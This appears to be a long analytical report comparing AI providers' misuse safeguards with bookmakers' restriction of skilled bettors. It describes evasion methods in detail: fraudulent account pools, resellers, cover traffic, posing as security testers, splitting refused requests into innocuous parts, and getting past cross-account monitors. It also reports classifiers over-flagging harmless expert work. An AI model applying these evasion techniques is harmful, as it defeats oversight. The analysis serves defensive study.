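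Reviewers may reject a valid appeal or restore an account that deserved its ban. Anthropic decides some appeals in the period after they were filed, and it has warned of slower responses than usual. The success rate of appeals tripled in 2026, which could mean that the company was making more mistakes, that its reviewers had become more generous, or that more innocent people were appealing.

Bookmakers face a similar difficulty with customers who leave after a stake cut, but a bookmaker could restore a random sample of accounts and watch how they bet. Restoring access to people suspected of building weapons would be reckless. Anthropic could instead have staff review a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, and publish how many were mistaken. This would give a much better estimate, though a reviewer who sees only an account's requests may still be unable to tell what the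 user intended.

### Harmless requests that classifiers stop

Wrong fallbacks are harder to count than wrong bans because users can't formally appeal them and can only send feedback. The published figure of less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions at launch includes both correct and mistaken fallbacks, and it isn't broken down by user.

The safeguards were broad at first. Understanding AI reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after the launch, though Fable 5 soon answered it normally. Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, complained that Fable rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media. At the end of June Anthropic introduced a stricter cybersecurity classifier and acknowledged that it would flag harmless requests more often during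 routine coding and debugging.

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that a retrained classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice and described harmless uses in more detail. If the new classifier is right about the requests it lets through, at least that share of the earlier biology fallbacks was unnecessary. The announcement includes no estimate of how many of the remaining fallbacks are unnecessary. Fable 5 still passes dual-use work to Opus 5, which Anthropic says makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

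Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless requests if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose that one biology request in 100,000 comes from someone who intends harm, and that the classifier catches 99% of such requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of ten million requests, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 100,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. In the earlier betting example, 45% of the flagged customers were sharp, mainly because sharp bettors were far more common, at 1% of all customers.

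A bookmaker whose flags were correct one time in 1,000 would lose money by acting on them. An AI provider might reasonably accept that ratio if most harmless users got a nearly equivalent answer from the weaker model and the restriction stopped dangerous users from causing a disaster. Banning people on the same evidence would be much harder to justify, which is presumably why providers use thresholds and warnings before they suspend accounts.

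### Subject and skill

A safety classifier usually flags a request for its subject rather than its author's skill. A beginner and a professor who paste in the same question about a virus would normally get the same result, and a brilliant tax lawyer may never see a fallback. A classifier is therefore more like the maximum stake that a bookmaker sets for each market than a personal stake factor. The maximum on an obscure tennis match is low for everyone, but it affects specialists in such matches most.

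Experts are stopped more often for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 users each ask 50 questions a week. Ten of them are biologists who each ask 40 biology questions, and everyone else asks one. If the classifier stops 10% of biology questions, whoever asks them, each biologist gets four fallbacks a week and each other user gets one every ten weeks. The biologists are 1% of the users but get 29% of the fallbacks. Their questions are also more likely to concern dual-use work. If the classifier stops half of the biologists' biology questions and still 10% of everyone else's, the biologists get 67% of the fallbacks.

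*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes independent tests of Fable 5 in June 2026 that found this kind of concentration. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

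Vals AI also scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions it refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The two scores were nearly the same on Vals AI's overall index of economically useful tasks, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%. That drop consists of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5 refused them, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37% of the test. These results predate the August update and would probably be better for biology now.

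With Opus 4.8 filling in, Fable 5 still came second on GPQA Diamond. A fallback may therefore do an expert little harm on a short exam question, even though an outright refusal does a lot. The harm could be greater on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests extended work by AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those where its safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. Part of the gap may be because the diverted tasks were harder, but Opus 4.8 was also weaker on the test as a whole, passing 15.8% of tasks.

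The first of the three claims, that restriction selects against visible skill, is therefore only partly true of AI accounts. Limits on heavy users depend on how much they use the service, and classifiers flag requests mainly by topic. Skill matters indirectly, because specialists ask more of the questions that classifiers flag, and the flags accumulate on their accounts. Anthropic tells people who use Fable 5 even for routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates. A penetration tester, who breaks into clients' systems with their permission, could collect more flags in a week than a careful criminal does in a year. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer verification programmes for such professionals, but a tester who has not yet been approved is more likely than the criminal to reach a threshold for suspension.

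## How restricted AI users spread and disguise their use

Most of what AI providers publish about disguise comes from reports on accounts they have banned, whose users include rival laboratories, propagandists, fraudsters and hackers. None of the cases below involves a biologist or penetration tester who opened a second account to avoid fallbacks. Several of the methods still resemble those of restricted bettors, though hiding tends to cost AI users much less.

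### Three campaigns against Claude

Anthropic published its first detailed account of large-scale distillation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, in February 2026. The company accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and Claude's answer.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
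|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | coding, data analysis, computer vision, agents that use tools and operate computers |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use by agents |

MiniMax was responsible for almost four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller but more varied. It had Claude write out the reasoning behind completed answers and grade other answers so that DeepSeek could reward its own models for good ones during training. It also had Claude write uncontroversial replies, which Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted for teaching its models to steer conversations away from topics that China censors.

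DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in sync. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, but of several different types, which made it harder to tell that they were connected. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" about who was responsible. It relied on internet addresses and on data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check its conclusions because it didn't publish the records.

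### Later accusations and the replies

Anthropic next accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June 2026. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic alleged that almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory, Qwen, had used Claude illicitly between 22 April and 5 June. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, puts the number of exchanges at nearly 29 million.

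By September the estimate was much higher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July. This period overlaps with the one in the letter, so the two figures can't be added together. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of those exchanges came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with about 640,000 a day during the period in the letter. Either Alibaba greatly increased its use of Claude, or Anthropic had failed to recognise much of it in June.

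China's Ministry of Commerce rejected American accusations of this kind. In a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*), the ministry said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The statement doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

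Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by 25 June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted an expert, Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely used technique and said the accusations were meant to hold China back. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, one of the companies Anthropic went on to accuse in September.

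Anthropic isn't neutral either, because it competes with these companies and uses their campaigns to argue for restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) make similar accusations against six companies, which they say also distilled models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. This gives the accusations some support, but Anthropic shares evidence with the authorities, so the agencies may be relying partly on the same material. The advisory also gets at least one date wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

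The networks of false accounts very likely exist, since some of the people who run them advertise. Claims about the exact numbers, and about which companies are behind each campaign, depend much more on trusting the accusers.

### Resellers and proxy bettors

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Customers in China can use a reseller, which forwards their requests to Claude through accounts registered abroad and returns the answers. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants run such businesses. Resellers advertise on ordinary websites and take payment in yuan.

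A reseller does for an AI user roughly what a proxy does for a sharp bettor, because the firm sees somebody else's account. But a proxy bettor is a real person with a betting history, whom the sharp bettor has to find, persuade and pay. Resellers create accounts in bulk with false identities and often with stolen cards, and software can run thousands of them. Anthropic found one network managing more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, while the gambler Billy Walters had 1,600 accounts at his peak.

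Some of the accounts belong to real customers, who don't know that anyone else is using them. Anthropic describes hackers who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A proxy bettor, by contrast, has agreed to the arrangement and can ask for half the profit.

AI users can also divide their work more easily than bettors can. A sharp bettor with several accounts at one bookmaker has to choose between staking more and staying hidden for longer. A laboratory that wants a million answers for training needs each answer only once, so it can get them all by sending 100 requests from each of 10,000 accounts.

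Resellers, like proxies, can cheat the people they serve. Some record their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, and Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts to train its models. Anthropic also says MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect conversations. A laboratory that buys transcripts doesn't need an account, so banning accounts affects it only through its suppliers. Betting has no real equivalent, since a bettor can't profit from someone else's past bets.

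According to Anthropic, Moonshot went further and secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, then showed them Claude's answers. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. Alan Solomon's proxy misled him in a similar way, telling him that his bets had gone to a bookmaker who didn't exist.

### Ordinary requests as cover

The network with over 20,000 accounts mixed distillation requests with unrelated requests from other customers, which made the distillation harder to detect. If, for example, each account sent 1,000 requests a week and 50 were for distillation, 95% of any single account's requests would be ordinary, yet the network would collect a million exchanges a week for the laboratory. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the real proportions.

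The closest betting counterpart to a reseller's cover traffic is priming, but priming costs the bettor money. The reseller earns money from its cover traffic because its other customers pay for those requests. In this respect the reseller is more like a syndicate that bets through a heavy gambler's account.

Mixing works well for distillation because each request can look harmless. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. Mixing would be less useful to someone who wanted help with a pathogen, because a safety classifier that recognises one dangerous request can stop it, however many harmless requests the same account has sent.

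Spreading requests over many accounts can also make each account look less busy. The last column of this table is calculated from figures Anthropic has disclosed. Xiaomi and Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, are two more of the companies Anthropic accused in September.

| Campaign in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, requests passed on from its customers | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 | about 6 |
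| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 | about 13 |
| Alibaba, April to June | almost 25,000 | nearly 29 million | 45 | about 26 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | about 280 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 | about 860 |

A person who uses Claude at work could easily send 26 requests a day. Hardly anyone would type 860, though a programmer who leaves an agent running might reach that number. The averages are calculated as if every account was active for the whole period. If Anthropic was banning accounts and resellers were replacing them, the accounts in use on a given day would have sent more requests than the averages in the table.

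### Returning after a ban

Anthropic says Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Alibaba was apparently sharing a reseller's network with its competitors. A bettor who loses an account has to find another person willing to provide one, or revive an old account, as Walters says Phil Mickelson did.

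People with far fewer resources than Alibaba also return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how "Stop News", a Russian propaganda operation that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier, came back with new ChatGPT accounts to write for the same fake news websites. The operators asked for far fewer images than before and more video scripts, some apparently meant for other companies' video models.

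The change might have been an attempt to avoid notice. A French government agency had already observed that the operation used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published their findings. Or the operators may simply have decided that video was more effective. Coming back can't have taken much money or effort, because they did it for a news brand whose X account had 172 followers in August 2025.

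OpenAI says that scammers very often start again after a disruption, with some changes in behaviour, but it doesn't say how many return and how many give up. Its investigators see no further activity from scammers who give up or from those who return undetected.

Having several accounts is weaker evidence of disguise than returning after a ban. OpenAI banned a group of Korean-language accounts that were developing malicious software, and each account appeared to work on a single task. The users could have divided the work to keep OpenAI from seeing the whole project, but they could equally have been employees in an office, each with their own account and task. DeepSeek's synchronised traffic is similarly ambiguous, since Anthropic thinks it increased speed and reliability as well as helping to avoid detection.

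### Switching to another company's model

People who misuse AI often use more than one company's models. In 2025, Anthropic exposed a propaganda operation that OpenAI linked to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian propagandist who used ChatGPT to write articles and also asked it for prompts to use with Google's Gemini. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps that used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for other tasks.

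None of these examples shows that a restriction caused the switch. Many honest customers use one model for text and another for images, just as many recreational bettors have accounts with several bookmakers. Two other cases are more informative because the person or company changed their approach after meeting an obstacle.

Zhipu is the clearer of the two cases. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5 and gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. The safeguards on Fable 5 therefore protected that model and moved the activity to others. Whether they reduced the harm depends on how much less Zhipu could learn from the other models, which Anthropic doesn't estimate.

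In the other case, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked in October 2025 for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found posts online that matched the report, though hardly anyone had viewed them.

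If the user hadn't come back to the same account, OpenAI wouldn't have learned that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead. The user's other documents mentioned Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, running on the operation's own computers. OpenAI doesn't know whether one of these models planned the campaign. The operation had hundreds of staff, who could have planned it themselves.

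Restricted AI users can download a model and run it on their own computers. They need no provider's permission to do this, and no provider sees their requests, but the best downloadable models are some months behind the best commercial ones. Restricted bettors have no equivalent, because even if they move to a rival bookmaker or an illegal one, somebody still has to accept the bet.

Some restricted users disguise their location rather than switch to a model that is open to them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups that used VPNs to reach ChatGPT from China, where OpenAI doesn't allow access. One group spread complaints about American data centres' electricity use, and the other criticised American tariffs. Both could presumably have used a Chinese model without hiding, and OpenAI says it cannot tell why they chose an American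 one.

### Claiming to be a security tester

A user can also stay with the same provider and give a respectable reason for a suspicious request. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences.

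Sharp bettors who pose as recreational customers hide their skill. The hackers didn't need to, because real security testers are also highly skilled and ask similar questions. They had to misrepresent only their purpose, which takes one sentence. A bettor's pose requires a record of believable bets, which the bookmaker can check against the closing odds. An AI provider usually has no way to check a claim such as "I have permission to test this network" unless it asks for proof.

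A user may instead ask for pieces of work that need no explanation. OpenAI describes a Russian-speaking developer of malicious software who ran several ChatGPT accounts. After ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious content, the developer asked for components that could also have had innocent uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. The refusals do seem to have influenced the disguise in this case. OpenAI found no evidence that the developer gained abilities not already available from public sources.

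### Whether restriction caused the disguise

The Chinese distillation campaigns are the largest known cases of disguise among AI users, but they are poor evidence that profiling leads skilled customers to disguise their use. Anthropic excluded these companies because of their location or ownership, before they had shown what they would do with Claude. A closer parallel in betting would be someone, skilled or not, who uses a VPN to reach a bookmaker that doesn't serve their country.

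The laboratories might have hidden their use even if Anthropic had accepted Chinese customers, because a company that openly collected millions of answers to train a rival model would risk losing its account. Lifting the regional ban would probably have led some harmless Chinese users to stop disguising their use, but not the laboratories.

Alibaba's move to a second pool and Zhipu's change of model show that restrictions affect behaviour, but both companies were already using fraudulent accounts by then. The restrictions changed how or where the companies hid, whereas a stake cut can lead a bettor who had been betting openly to start hiding by borrowing a friend's account.

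Usage limits may encourage people to spread their use across accounts. Someone who wants 50 times the weekly allowance of a flat-price plan can pay for the extra use or open 50 accounts, which may be much cheaper. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that Chinese AI companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers to save money. The limit on each subscription gives these companies a reason to buy more subscriptions, even without a regional ban. An honest programmer who has used up a weekly allowance has the same incentive on a smaller scale.

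It is unknown how many honest users respond to restrictions by opening a second account. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable ones it found and are not typical of misuse, and a programmer with two subscriptions would not be notable or pose much of a threat. A provider could check its own data to see whether customers who had just reached a limit or had several fallbacks were more likely than similar customers to open a second account.

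## Whether restriction makes AI misuse harder to detect

Users who spread their activity over several accounts can avoid detection by a provider that counts suspicious requests separately for each account. But accounts used together usually have something in common that the provider can look for. Whether restriction makes misuse harder to detect therefore depends on how well the provider can link accounts and whether the activity stays on its service.

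### One campaign, sixty accounts

Suppose an actor sends 600 suspicious requests a week, and the provider investigates any account that sends 20 or more in a week. A single account would pass 20 on the first day. If the actor spreads the requests evenly over 60 accounts, each sends 10 and none reaches the threshold.

The provider can lower the threshold to 8, which catches all 60 accounts. But some ordinary users, such as students of computer security or novelists asking about poisons, also send requests that look suspicious. If 0.1% of a million ordinary accounts send 8 or more of these requests a week, the provider also flags 1,000 harmless users, and fewer than 6% of the flagged accounts belong to the actor. The improvement may not last, because an actor who noticed the change could get below the new threshold by adding 26 accounts.

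Linking the accounts works much better. Once the provider knows that all 60 belong together, it counts 600 again and can leave the threshold at 20. Linking just two accounts is enough to reach it. But wrong links cause false alarms. A provider that treated everyone at one internet address as a single user would flag a university with 500 students if each student sent one suspicious request every 25 weeks.

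### Detection across accounts

Providers don't publish how they link accounts, but researchers have tested several methods. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) first built an attack to defend against. They gave a weaker AI model hard exercises from a hacking benchmark, and it sent small pieces of each one to a stronger model in separate conversations, which stood in for separate accounts. The weaker model solved none of the exercises by itself, but solved 37% to 40% of them this way. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly all the attacks that stayed within a single conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

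Their own monitor first scores each request for suspicion, as a safety classifier does. It then converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar conversations from other users. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and judges whether they are parts of one attack. About 99% of requests pass through with almost no extra delay.

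The researchers hid the attacks among harmless conversations, and counted an attack as caught once the monitor refused any of its requests:

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
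| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier when it looked across accounts, but it still missed a third of them when harmless traffic was heavier. Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100. If a provider handled a million conversations a day and refused 1.5% of the harmless ones, it would refuse about 15,000 harmless conversations a day.

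The researchers also had six people, some of them co-authors, attack the monitor for two months. All six could see how it scored and grouped their requests. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs and tended to reuse variants of the same attack even after changing IDs. The monitor flagged requests more often as related ones accumulated in other sessions. Opening a new account therefore doesn't completely separate users from their earlier requests if the provider compares requests across accounts.

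The detection system in *Magnet* (2026) combines one user's requests across separate sessions, but assumes the user keeps to one account.

Detection is harder when the accounts share no payment details, addresses or devices. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) mixed 50 simulated distillation accounts, each about as active as an ordinary user, into real chat traffic. Monitors that assessed each account separately caught almost none of these campaigns. Monitors that searched for groups of accounts with unusually similar interests caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. One of these group monitors still caught campaigns padded with ordinary questions in at least half of the weeks.

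Ordinary users coordinate too, for instance when a whole class has the same homework, so a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive harmless group that week. In Khilar's simulation, harmless teams running a standard maths test on a model from a few accounts set off one detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did.

The simulated campaigns also made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. When their share was 2.5% or less, no detector both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. The 60 accounts in the example above are 0.006% of a million, so this kind of monitoring would be very unlikely to find them on its own. The method did much better when it was given 30% of a campaign's accounts, recovering almost all of the campaign, but it also needed the campaign's size, which a provider wouldn't know.

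The timing of requests can provide another link. Campaign software often runs a fixed number of workers, each of which waits for an answer before it sends another request. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, gives the example of eight workers sharing 40 accounts. If the workers are always busy, about eight accounts are waiting for an answer at any moment. Forty unrelated people who were each busy a fifth of the time would also average eight, but the number would usually vary between about 3 and 13. A simple ratio captures the difference:

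R = variance of the number of busy accounts / sum of each account's own variance

For the unrelated people, each account's variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the variances of the 40 accounts add up to 6.4, and R is about 1. For the eight workers, the number of busy accounts hardly varies, so R is close to zero.

Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, a ranking based on timing placed the rest above most unrelated accounts within 20 minutes for several kinds of campaign software. Scores ranged from 0.92 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. At 0.92, a campaign account among about 3,000 accounts, the most used in the tests, would on average rank below about 240 unrelated ones. A company that spreads its work over several of its own accounts produces the same timing pattern, so timing alone is a poor reason to ban anyone.

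Both of Khilar's methods are better at finding accounts related to known ones than at finding a campaign with no known accounts. A provider therefore has reason to look for related accounts before it bans the first one it finds. With timing data, that search might take less than half an hour.

### What the provider loses

After a provider bans an account, it receives no more requests from that account but can still study the existing records. In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned over a year for breaking its rules on hacking, and said it had updated its classifiers as a result. But old records show little about how the same people behave after a ban, and they learn from the ban that something they did was detected.

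A case from Anthropic's September report illustrates the loss. In May 2026, a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous, though it could also have helped develop vaccines. The investigation that followed led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic doesn't claim the scientists intended harm.

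Anthropic banned the accounts it had found. The platform's operator returned within days and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The developer then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and tested that requests Claude would normally refuse did not reach it. The scientists could still use Claude for other work through partner services with zero data retention.

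Anthropic therefore received fewer of the requests it most wanted to know about, and could see less of the rest. It learned of the change partly because the developer had used Claude to write much of the code. A more careful developer could have used another model for that too.

This case resembles that of restricted bettors more than the distillation campaigns do, because a classifier blocked specialists' requests and their supplier found a way around it. But the platform was already hiding its location before the classifier blocked the grant application. The case therefore shows a restriction making existing disguise more thorough, which is a weaker finding than evidence that a restriction led honest users to start hiding.

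Some people use several companies' models, so other providers may still have useful evidence about a banned user. But they may not know it matters unless someone tells them. Anthropic says it shared its findings about the biology platform with the other AI companies affected.

### What the banned user loses

A ban at least interrupts the harm, and replacing the account takes time and money. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests how a provider could measure the delay. Testers try to get harmful answers from a model, and whenever the provider would have banned them, it adds time to their score instead. To decide how much time to add, it asks a separate team to get past its identity checks and open new accounts.

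Suppose a new account takes three hours to set up and lasts for 20 harmful answers. Someone who needs 200 answers must replace the account nine times, which adds 27 hours. That could deter a beginner, but it matters much less to a reseller's customer. Bans probably discourage amateurs more than organisations, just as stake cuts do in betting.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that people who keep changing accounts may also need new payment methods and new ways to pass verification.

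Faster bans raise the cost further because a campaign needs more accounts. Khilar quotes a report that classifiers now ban distillation accounts "often in less than two hours" after they join a campaign. If the roughly 3,500 accounts that Alibaba used on its busiest day had each lasted only two hours, it would have needed about 42,000 to send as many requests. Catching a campaign quickly also limits what a rival can learn. In Khilar's simulations, a campaign caught after one week had already raised the copying model's score on a maths test by 8.8 percentage points, more than half of the 15.9-point gain from 10,000 questions.

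Disguise can also make the activity less useful. Campaigns that escaped every detector improved the copying model at most 42% as much as an easily detectable campaign did, partly because the model learned little from questions chosen to look ordinary. This result comes from one small model and one maths test. It may not apply to a company that already forwards real customers' requests, since it has plenty of ordinary questions to hide among.

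Running many accounts also leaves evidence that a single account wouldn't, such as the shared payments, synchronised timing and repeated prompts in the distillation campaigns. Alibaba added the same fixed instruction to each request. Earlier bans can help with later cases, as when Anthropic found that one reseller's account used the same proxy servers as a group of accounts it had already banned. But these clues make up for only part of what splitting requests across accounts hides, because 600 suspicious requests from one account would have been obvious without them.

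### How often banned users return

Wikipedia provides some of the best data on people who return after a ban. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) studied 8,551 cases in which Wikipedia banned a user, the user opened another account, and Wikipedia banned that one too. The median user came back after just under five days.

| Median | First account | Replacement |
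|---|---|---|
| Time active | 18 days | 3.5 days |
| Edits | 15 | 6 |

Wikipedia caught most of the replacement accounts sooner than the originals, but 32% lasted longer. The returning users also edited faster once they were back. Based on the medians, the first account made 0.83 edits a day, and the replacement made six edits in the 8.3 days after the ban, or 0.72 a day including the days of absence. These rates are approximate because they combine medians, but the ban seems to have reduced these users' activity surprisingly little.

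Users whose replacement accounts outlasted their original ones swore less than before and chose usernames less similar to their old ones. Yet they returned to the same pages more than the users whom Wikipedia caught quickly. People can change their style fairly easily, but they usually come back because they still want the same thing. The researchers' model used such signs and could often recognise a returning user after three edits. It would rank a returning user as more suspicious than an ordinary newcomer about 85% of the time. That is useful for choosing whom to investigate but too unreliable for automatic bans.

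The study includes only people who came back and were caught, so it cannot show what share of banned users return or how long the undetected ones last. Niverthi and colleagues cite Reddit's estimate that its moderators identify only 10% of evaders. An AI provider has payment records that Wikipedia lacks, which should make returning users easier to recognise. But a reseller with spare accounts can replace a banned one at once, while the median Wikipedia evader took days to return.

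### Moving to downloadable models

A banned user can also switch to a downloadable (open-weight) model, which no provider monitors. Refusals offer little protection either. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that one leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given.

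Such a user mainly gives up capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had measured a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Single tests can give a different impression. GLM-5.3, which tops Epoch AI's open-weight ranking, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 at finding known software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

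The gap between closed and open-weight models limits how long a ban can keep a particular ability from someone. Suppose a closed model makes a new kind of attack possible on 1 January, and an open-weight model catches up in mid-July. A ban on 1 February denies the user that ability for five and a half months, but a ban on 1 July denies it for only two weeks. Banning someone from a year-old model may not take away any hacking ability, yet the provider can no longer see what that person is doing.

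Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models has made the dispute over access to Anthropic's strongest hacking model pointless. That goes too far if defenders make good use of the time before open-weight models catch up. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. Closed models also keep improving, so a banned user who switches to an open-weight model stays behind. CAISI, an American government testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

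For some attacks, though, open-weight models are already good enough. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. A ban from Claude or ChatGPT would do little to prevent such attacks. Price is no obstacle to using open-weight models either, since a long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

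Nobody knows how many banned users make this move, because the provider that banned them can no longer see them. Axios reports that attackers used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, but those attackers may have preferred such tools from the start.

### Watching or blocking

A bookmaker that suspects a customer is a skilled bettor can keep taking the customer's bets and learn from them at a modest cost. An AI provider can't take back its answer to a dangerous request, and unlike a bookmaker, it often won't see the outcome. Letting a suspected customer continue in order to watch them can therefore be far more damaging for a provider than for a bookmaker, and less informative.

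Providers sometimes watch accounts before banning them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that detects suspicious activity, investigates it, tries to establish who is responsible, and then bans the accounts. With resellers, Anthropic tries to trace accounts to an organisation so that it can act against the whole network instead of banning them one by one.

Whether that is wise depends on the harm that could happen in the meantime. Suppose the provider in the first example has lowered its threshold to 8 and flagged 1,060 accounts. It can ban them all now, or watch for a week to find out which 60 belong together. If each mistaken ban costs the provider and the user $100 between them, watching saves $100,000. But the actor gets another 600 answers:

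cost of watching = answers × chance that an answer leads to a successful attack × harm per success

If one answer in 6,000 leads to a success, a week of watching allows 0.1 successes on average. These figures are illustrative:

| Harm per success | Expected harm from watching | Saved by avoiding mistaken bans | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 | Watch |
| $1 million | $100,000 | $100,000 | Equal |
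| $100 million | $10 million | $100,000 | Block |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $100,000 | Block |

The chance of success is a guess, but for the worst harms the conclusion barely depends on it. For a harm of $10 billion, watching would be worthwhile only if fewer than one answer in 60 million led to a success.

Watching may also prevent later attacks if it helps the provider remove a whole network that would otherwise return within days. If watching allows 0.1 expected successes now but prevents 0.3 later, it reduces expected harm however large each success is. This can be worthwhile against scammers, who repeat the same fraud thousands of times. With a pathogen, a single success could be the disaster the provider is trying to prevent. The later benefit also depends on investigators finding the network, while the actor already has the answers.

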